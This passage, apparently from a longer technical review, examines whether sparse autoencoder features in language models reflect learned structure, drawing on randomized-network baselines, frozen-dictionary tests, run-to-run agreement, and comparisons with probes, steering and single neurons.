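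Even if one model clearly predicted V1 responses best, we might not learn much from it about how V1 works. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that as models of the brain get better at prediction, they tend to give scientists less understanding of it. A deep network has millions of parameters with no obvious meaning, compared with the eight easily interpreted parameters of a Gabor function. Measuring how well models predict responses is a good way to find out that a simple theory is missing something, but it may not show what is missing.

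Experiments that test a single assumption could be more informative. Bornschein and colleagues propose recording from several simple cells that respond to the same place while showing two lines, first separately and then crossing. The response to the crossing should differ considerably from the responses to the separate lines in the linear model, and differ less in the occlusion model. Brito and Gerstner propose testing whether real synapses follow nonlinear Hebbian learning by independently varying the firing rates on the two sides of a synapse and measuring how its strength changes.

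## Readable sparse autoencoder features from random networks and random dictionaries

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a descendant of Olshausen and Field's method, splits the internal activity of a language model into thousands of units called latents. Researchers often judge SAEs as people judged the 1996 filters, by inspecting the learned features. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as legal terms or DNA sequences. This does not by itself show that the language model computes with these concepts, because SAEs also produce readable latents when the model has random weights and has learned nothing. And SAEs whose dictionaries are partly random do nearly as well as ordinary ones on some standard tests.

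### From image patches to activations

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token starts as a list of numbers called its embedding, and each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. So at any layer, the model represents a token by a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of activations, often with thousands of entries.

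Many neurons in these networks respond in several unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) gives superposition as one possible cause. In superposition, a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. If only a few features are present at a time, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sparse sum of directions from an overcomplete dictionary, as an image patch was in the 1996 model.

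An SAE tries to recover that dictionary. It computes the latents $\mathbf{z}$ and a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as

$$\mathbf{z}=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big\langle \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j| \Big\rangle$$

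Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The loss is Olshausen and Field's objective with activations in place of pixels and the absolute value as the sparsity penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which every decoder column also has length one, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field rescaled their basis functions.

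An SAE differs from Olshausen and Field's model mainly in the inference step. Their coefficients settle gradually while overlapping basis functions inhibit each other, whereas an SAE computes all its latents in one pass. Suppose that two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.5, and that $\mathbf{x}$ contains only the first, with strength 1. If the encoder weights are twice the decoder directions and the biases are $-1$, the latents are correctly $2\times1-1=1$ and $2\times0.5-1=0$. If the strength doubles, they become 3 and 1, so the second latent is active even though its feature is absent. Olshausen and Field's procedure could subtract the overlap at any strength.

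Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and extracted many interpretable features. *Towards Monosemanticity* presented the features as better units of analysis than neurons, and as a path to breaking complex networks down into parts people can understand.

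An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to check by hand, so researchers usually have another language model read passages in which a latent is active and write a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and its success rate is the auto-interpretability score. A high score shows that the description fits the latent. It is also evidence that the model being studied learned to compute with the concept, but only if readable latents would be rare in a network that had learned nothing.

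### Saliency maps that survive random weights

Image classification had a similar problem earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision, and people often judged such maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead compared each trained network's map with one from a network of the same design with random weights. A method that gives the same map for both networks can't be showing what the trained one learned.

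They took a classifier trained on ImageNet and randomized its weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. The plain gradient measures how much the class score changes with each pixel. It changed substantially, as did the GradCAM maps. Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

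Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training set. On a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing that would help it classify new digits.

Some methods, including integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, fell in between. Maps from these two still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization. Their absolute values stayed correlated with those of the original maps, but the correlation between the signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline comes from multiplying by the input. A black background pixel has a value of zero, so its product with any gradient is zero, and the object's shape remains visible even if the gradient is noise.

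The maps that failed the test looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that needs no training and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues explain the likeness with a network that applies one random 3 by 3 filter $w$ everywhere, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\;w_{kl}$$

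where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is either the sum of the weights or zero. Near an edge some of them can differ, and the gradient becomes a partial sum that stands out from its surroundings. The map then shows edges because the image contains edges, and the random filter adds nothing that the network has learned.

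The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its saliency maps changed considerably once the weights were random.

### Readable latents in untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) applied the same idea to SAEs. They used the Pythia models, a family of openly available transformers, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions.

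They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model's actual state before training. For the other two, they redrew each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. They also replaced the token embeddings in one of these versions and kept the trained embeddings in the other. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

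To score an SAE, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random and had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 describe each one. The same model then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

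The trained and random networks had similar scores, much closer to each other than to the control. This held across model sizes and layers, and also in tests on two of the models where the SAEs had ten times as much training data. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. In the largest model, the trained network's scores appeared to drop in the later layers, possibly because abstract latents are harder to describe than simple ones.

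Another of their comparisons suggests that the auto-interpretability score depends little on the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, they trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It was clearly worse than the full-sized SAEs at reconstruction and at preserving the model's predictions, but its score was similar.

The control is a fairly easy baseline to beat. It uses fresh noise for every token, so the activations have almost nothing to do with the text, and no description in terms of words could fit them. The control shows that the scoring method can give low scores, but a random network is a much better test of what training contributed. Another problem, pointed out by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is that averaging over randomly picked latents doesn't penalize an SAE whose most frequently active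 latents are unreadable.

### Single words and abstract concepts

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in a way the scores did not capture. They took the passages in which a latent was most active and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ of the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is zero if the latent responds to one token only, and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight.

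In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be low and did not rise with depth, so most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Entropy was consistently high in the control, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept. Entropy and score together were more informative. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions, while such latents in the random networks generally had poor descriptions.

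Individual latents make the difference easier to see. One from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was most active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from layer 4, responded to "papers" in passages about abrasives, student essays and vehicle documents. People can easily recognize such a pattern, and a description that mentions the word will predict it well. But the latent evidently doesn't separate the meanings of the word, which is part of what we would hope to find in the twelfth layer of a language model. In layer 8 of the trained model, by contrast, one latent was most active on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and its description referred to economic concepts. (Many latents of the trained model are also simple. One in its input layer responds to the word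 "Security".)

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that earlier comparisons on other models gave different results. Bricken and colleagues found that the latents in a one-layer transformer were more interpretable with trained weights than with random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found a clear advantage for trained weights in a chess model.

The chess model is an eight-layer transformer that learned from the written moves of 16 million human games. It never saw a board, but 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal, and researchers can read the positions of the pieces from its activations. This gave Karvonen and colleagues a list of features to look for, such as a knight on f3, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each feature $g$ in the list $G$, they found the latent that detects it best, and then they averaged the results:

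$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_j\,F_1(z_j;\,g)$$

$F_1$ combines precision and recall. Suppose a latent is active in 100 positions, 95 of which have a knight on f3, and 190 positions in all have a knight there. Its precision is 0.95, its recall is 0.5, and its $F_1$ is $2\times0.95\times0.5/(0.95+0.5)$, or about 0.66.

Whether a knight stands on f3 depends on the whole game so far, so a latent that responds to one written move can't detect it reliably. Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their latents reflect surface properties such as certain tokens. Such latents can get a perfect auto-interpretability score but add little to coverage, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the chess and Pythia results. Karvonen and colleagues admit that coverage is limited by which features the researchers thought of in advance, and nobody has a comparable list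 of features for ordinary language.

### Structure already in the text

It is not too surprising that a random transformer yields latents for single words. Each position holds exactly one token from the vocabulary, so the current token's identity is about as sparse as a signal can be. Even a random embedding gives a word the same vector every time it occurs, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers.

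Heap and colleagues make a more general argument. Suppose that the inputs are sparse sums of directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{s}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{s}$ are zero. If a random layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{s}$$

The sparse coefficients $\mathbf{s}$ stay the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE trained on the output could find the columns of $WD$ and recover the same readable coefficients. Whitening likewise turns one mixture of sparse sources into another, which is why ICA and k-means can still find the sources afterwards.

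Real transformers aren't linear, so Heap and colleagues ran simulations with a random two-layer network. They generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE could encode the sparse data much more sparsely than the Gaussian data at the same accuracy. Afterward, the difference was small. It seems that a random network's outputs are fairly sparse regardless of the input, so some of the sparseness might come from the network's design rather than from the text. Heap and colleagues also tried a standard set of word vectors, and a random network again made them easier to encode sparsely. They leave open whether the network's design or the text matters more.

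Neither cause involves anything the language model learned. In their later version, Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not enough to prove that SAEs have found learned structure in a trained model. They do not deny that SAEs find such structure.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so another way to test SAEs is to use artificial data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, since the closest of 3,200 random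 directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.35.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs each recovered 3 of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. In a more realistic setting, where some features were far more common than others, both designs explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%). Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

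An SAE can reconstruct data well with the wrong directions because its dictionary is so large. A random direction in 100 dimensions accounts for 1% of a data point's squared length on average, but the best of 3,200 accounts for $0.35^2$, or about 12%. An SAE can combine twenty directions, so it can approximate a data point in many ways without using the features that generated it.

However, the plain TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features in one setting. The data must therefore contain enough information to identify them, and the other designs' failure does not show that sparse dictionaries fail in general. TopK also recovered features best on a separate benchmark with more realistic correlations between features. With 100 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.49 for BatchTopK, yet all three explained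 at least 89% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because the setup was simplified, since on a real language model its advantage over partly random SAEs was no clearer than the other designs' advantage.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For their tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, where the activations have 2,304 dimensions and the SAEs had 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of restricted SAE:

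- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

Besides reconstruction and auto-interpretability, the researchers tested usefulness in two ways. In sparse probing, a simple classifier tries to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, using only the latent that best distinguishes it. Random guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, the researchers change latents to alter one fact in the model's output while trying to leave others unchanged. For example, the edited output might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how often the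 intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

For the BatchTopK design with about 160 active latents, the results were as follows:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

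In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieves all three scores. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but did badly at editing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the editing score but did worse at probing. It is also the baseline that comes close on interpretability, averaging 0.88 in the detailed results, whereas with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

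The editing scores are further apart than they look because an edit that changes nothing would still score about 0.5. It would never alter the intended fact but would always preserve the others, and the score averages the two. One frozen SAE on another model, Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. Measured from 0.5, the fully trained SAE in the table gains 0.22, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so we can learn very little from the baselines' scores of 0.49 to 0.51 there.

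Even the fully frozen versions are only partly random. The frozen decoder in the table started from random directions with the same covariance as real activations, so it contained some information about the data before training. Its explained variance falls to 0.43 and its probing score to 0.67 when the directions are drawn uniformly instead. Its encoder also learns freely and determines when each latent is active. Auto-interpretability and probing depend on those activations, so freezing the decoder restricts them only indirectly.

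The frozen encoder is a better test of whether latents can seem meaningful by chance. Its probing score of 0.64 is well above 0.5, which suggests that the best of 73,728 random directions will often track a concept fairly well. But these directions are in the activations of a trained language model, so they may still pick up something the model learned.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

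The match between the baselines and the ordinary SAE therefore depends mostly on the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues chose its cosine limit of 0.8 after noticing that ordinary SAEs do most of their learning early. After 10% of training, one SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and the cosines between its decoder directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8. They describe these adjustments as vanishingly small. They also calculated that there is less than a one in $10^{315}$ chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature.

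This calculation shows that a soft-frozen direction almost certainly can't line up exactly with a given feature. It can still get a good part of the way there. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the random starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ a feature of the language model, both of length one. In 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. Treating $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{f}$ as exactly perpendicular, consider

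$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

The vector $0.8\mathbf{r}+0.6\mathbf{f}$ has length one, because $0.64+0.36=1$. Its cosine with $\mathbf{r}$ is 0.8, which the constraint allows, and its cosine with $\mathbf{f}$ is 0.6. It has turned 37 degrees from $\mathbf{r}$, and the learned part, its component along $\mathbf{f}$, accounts for 36% of its squared length. For a random direction, the expected share is 0.04%.

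Several latents can do better together. If nine of them move towards the same feature and are equally active, their directions add up to

$$5.4\,\mathbf{f}+0.8\,(\mathbf{r}_1+\dots+\mathbf{r}_9)$$

The random parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, leaving a vector of length about $0.8\times\sqrt9=2.4$. The cosine between the sum and the feature is then $5.4/\sqrt{5.4^2+2.4^2}$, or 0.91. With around 160 latents active on each token, an SAE could do some averaging of this kind. The constraint allows it, but whether soft-frozen SAEs work this way is an open question.

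Korznikov and colleagues later tried stricter limits. At 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. They took the small drops in probing and editing as evidence that these tests don't depend much on learned directions. But a limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, about 15 times the typical chance value. When the decoder is fixed, editing drops to between 0.55 and 0.56, so a modest amount of learning in the decoder seems to matter a lot, at least for editing.

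Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so there could easily be real differences in the cases that did not reach significance.

The conclusions of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* became more cautious over time. An early summary described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines", and the February 2026 abstract concluded that they do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms. The abstract for ICML later that year attributes the poor recovery of planted features to three of four designs, and concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This claim about the metrics is much better supported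 than the earlier claims about SAEs.

### Two different failures

Edge filters and readable latents are both weak evidence, but for different reasons. Many methods produce edge filters, so finding them doesn't show which method the cortex resembles. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give plausible latents on both trained and untrained networks, so a readable latent doesn't show whether the language model learned the concept. In both cases the likelihood ratio is near one, but for edge filters the rival hypothesis is another theory of visual coding, and for SAE latents it is an untrained network.

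The second problem also occurs in vision. Sanger's network learned edge-like filters from blurred noise, so a researcher who judged the input by the filters might have thought it contained edges. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are closer to the situation with edge filters, because they apply different dictionaries to the same trained model and get similar scores on some tests.

Researchers can choose between theories of V1 only by measuring something the theories predict differently, such as the proportion of blob-like receptive fields. To show that a latent reflects learning, they need a measurement that changes when the network's weights are random, as coverage did for the chess model. A latent that passes this test may still not be a unit that the language model uses, because a different dictionary could divide the same learned activations in another way and also pass.

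## Tests that could validate sparse autoencoder features

Whether a test validates a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent depends on what someone wants to claim about the latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and distinguished four claims that are easy to confuse: that the SAE has recovered the true underlying features, that a latent's description is accurate, that the language model computes with the latent, and that the latent helps with some practical task. Any one of these claims can hold for a latent when the other three do not.

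### Randomized networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many methods for interpreting neural networks give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis, a common one at the time, did not correct for making many comparisons at once.

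Their remedy is a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies, and each time computes a number $T$ that measures how well the resulting explanation fits. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies with } T\ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}$$

The test checks whether training contributed anything to the finding. If the finding comes from the network's design, the text or the flexibility of the method, the copies should do about as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat every copy to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

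Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers that read some property from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes did better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but they never did significantly better than probes on 20 randomized copies of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, those on the middle layers passed the test and the others failed.

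They did not run the test on SAEs. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that an SAE would often fail if $T$ were the average auto-interpretability score. It would probably pass if $T$ were Karvonen and colleagues' measure of chess feature coverage.

Méloux and colleagues also mention a null model that rotates the activations at random instead of randomizing the weights, but this would be useless for SAEs. If $Q$ is the rotation, an SAE with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}Q^T$ and decoder $QW_{\text{dec}}$ turns the rotated activations into the same latents as the original SAE, with the same error. Every rotated copy would then score the same as the original, and the p-value would be 1 however much the model had learned.

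Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar for interpretability". The deeper trouble, in their view, is identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of the data:

$$\theta\neq\theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta\neq P_{\theta'}$$

One proposal is to treat an explanation as something to estimate, like a parameter. The explanation is a simpler model that should give correct answers to a chosen set of questions about the network, such as what the output would be if some component had a different value. The task is identifiable if only one explanation of the allowed kind has the lowest average error on those questions, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of the latents. Otherwise, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and the method determines which one a researcher reports.

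SAEs are meant to recover hidden concepts from activations alone, but without further information there may be no unique answer. Comparison with a randomized network can't show which dictionary is correct, since two incompatible dictionaries could both do better on the trained network than on any random one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability is so far only an analogy here, because nobody has defined most interpretability tasks precisely enough to prove anything about them.

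### Agreement between training runs

An easy way to check for the problem is to train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights. They should find the same features if the activations determine a unique set, but different ones if many dictionaries fit about equally well.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the two SAEs' latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, making the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents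 on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Across nine training runs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while adding latents reduced it. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones were also interpretable. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages.

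Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They pair the latents in the same way but report the average similarity,

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}'_{\sigma(i)})\big|$$

where $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{a}'_i$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs and $\sigma$ is a way of pairing them. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80. This sounds much better than 42%, but the two numbers measure different things. If six pairs in ten have a cosine of 0.95 and the other four have 0.58, the average is 0.80 although only 60% of the pairs clear Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

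Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs were less stable than SAEs with the older absolute-value penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues tuned each design to make its runs agree as much as possible, and they used a different part of the network, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

A uniqueness theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect dictionaries learned from the same data to agree. Suppose that every data point is an exact weighted sum of $k$ directions from the dictionary, and that no point arises from two different sets of coefficients with at most $k$ non-zero entries. Then a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ data points, where $n$ is the number of latents, determines the dictionary apart from order and scale. With 16 latents and 3 active at a time, this is already about 940,000 points, and with thousands of latents it is far more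 than anyone could collect. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so they don't meet the assumption that the sums are exact. The theorem shows that an overcomplete dictionary can be unique, which some people had doubted, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionaries of real SAEs are unique.

Disagreement between training runs doesn't prove the latents are wrong, either. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial data sets, SAEs had 160 latents for only 80 true features. The latents' directions matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77, because the spare latents could match the same features in several ways. On Pythia-160M, agreement rose with how often a latent was active, from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

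*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested how agreement depends on the amount of training data by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction and accuracy in detecting a known concept from a single latent came close to the reference with much less data, and in several settings the auto-interpretability score was higher with less data. Two SAEs can therefore have similar scores on the usual measures even when nearly all their latents differ.

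Ghosh and colleagues cite a possible reconciliation by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents fall into small groups whose combined span does recur between runs. For example, two runs could produce different axes for the same plane. That is acceptable if the goal is to learn what information is present, but it is evidence against the claim that each latent is a natural unit.

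Disagreement between runs is evidence against a unique set of features, but even if the runs agreed, that would be little evidence that the model uses the features they found. Edge filters recur far more reliably than SAE latents do, appearing from different random starts and under quite different learning rules, yet their recurrence doesn't establish whether the cortex uses a sparse code. Agreement between two runs of the same SAE design on the same activations is weaker evidence, because any bias in the method will affect both runs. We would also expect latents for common words to recur in a network with random weights.

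### Probes, steering and word counts

The information in an SAE's latents is already in the activations, so a simpler method might extract it just as well. If the SAE's way of dividing up the activations is special, its latents should have some advantage over directions found by simpler methods.

For a concept chosen in advance, the natural baseline is a probe trained on the original activations with the same labels. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, probes on SAE latents pooled across a text at first seemed to do better than ordinary probes, but the advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also pool information from the whole text. An earlier study with results favourable to SAEs had compared SAE classifiers with the activations at the last token only. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that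 this can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, since both looked at pooling.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. In the detection task, a method has to recognize texts that contain a concept, and guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, it has to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

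The simplest competitor takes the average activation over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it:

$$\mathbf{w}=\langle\mathbf{h}\rangle_{\text{with}}-\langle\mathbf{h}\rangle_{\text{without}}$$

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
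| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The concepts came from the SAEs' own list of descriptions, so one might have expected the SAEs to do well. Much of their failure at detection seems to lie in the descriptions, because choosing the latent with labelled texts raises the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But that is about what a classifier gets from counting words. (The word counts probably do better here than they would elsewhere, since a language model wrote the test texts and has habits of vocabulary.)

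Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe is nearly the best detector in the table but the worst at steering, so a direction that predicts a concept evidently does not necessarily produce that concept when used to steer the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag posts by topic, such as baseball, to find latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several topics but stayed below prompting.

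The result is good evidence that some latents steer well, but weaker evidence of how they compare with other methods. A user normally starts with a concept and needs a latent for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the pairs that matched best. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on their simpler tags than on AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might have as well.

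Other work also suggests that how latents are selected is a large part of the problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering on three models after choosing latents by how they change the model's confidence in its next token. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the latents that correlate most strongly with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Latents whose directions lie close to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, which makes sense if the SAE has split one concept among several latents.

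Even so, a simple direction sometimes outperforms SAE features by a wide margin. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, where a difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the entire gap.

### Single neurons

The model's own neurons are another alternative, and finding them takes no extra work. Researchers first argued for SAEs because they observed that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which SAE latents were more interpretable than neurons.

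Lamsiyah and colleagues nevertheless list neurons among the alternative units for explaining how a model computes, and they want any comparison to show what the sparse autoencoder adds.

Everyone who studies the same model finds the same neurons, an advantage that no score measures. The network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so its design fixes what the units are. Agreement between runs is therefore not in question, but a description of a neuron can still be wrong. Neurons can't replace SAEs everywhere, because the residual stream, where researchers train many SAEs, has no neurons of its own.

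### Does the model use the feature?

Researchers test whether a model computes with a latent by changing the latent and watching the output. They might set it to zero (ablation) or add its direction to the activations (steering). If the latent only accompanies the real cause, changing it should have little effect.

Most researchers choose which latents to change by looking at correlations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that this can be badly misleading. Suppose that the activations have two coordinates, and that the second is zero on every prompt we look at. The data would be identical whether the output was $x_1$ or $x_1+5x_2$, but steering along the second coordinate would have no effect on the first output and a large effect on the second. Correlations over such prompts cannot distinguish the two cases, however strong they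 are or however many prompts we use.

The gradient can. For an activation $H$, an output $F(H)$ and an edit $\Delta(H)$, Guo and colleagues calculate

$$\alpha=\big\langle \Delta(H)^{T}\,\nabla F(H)\big\rangle$$

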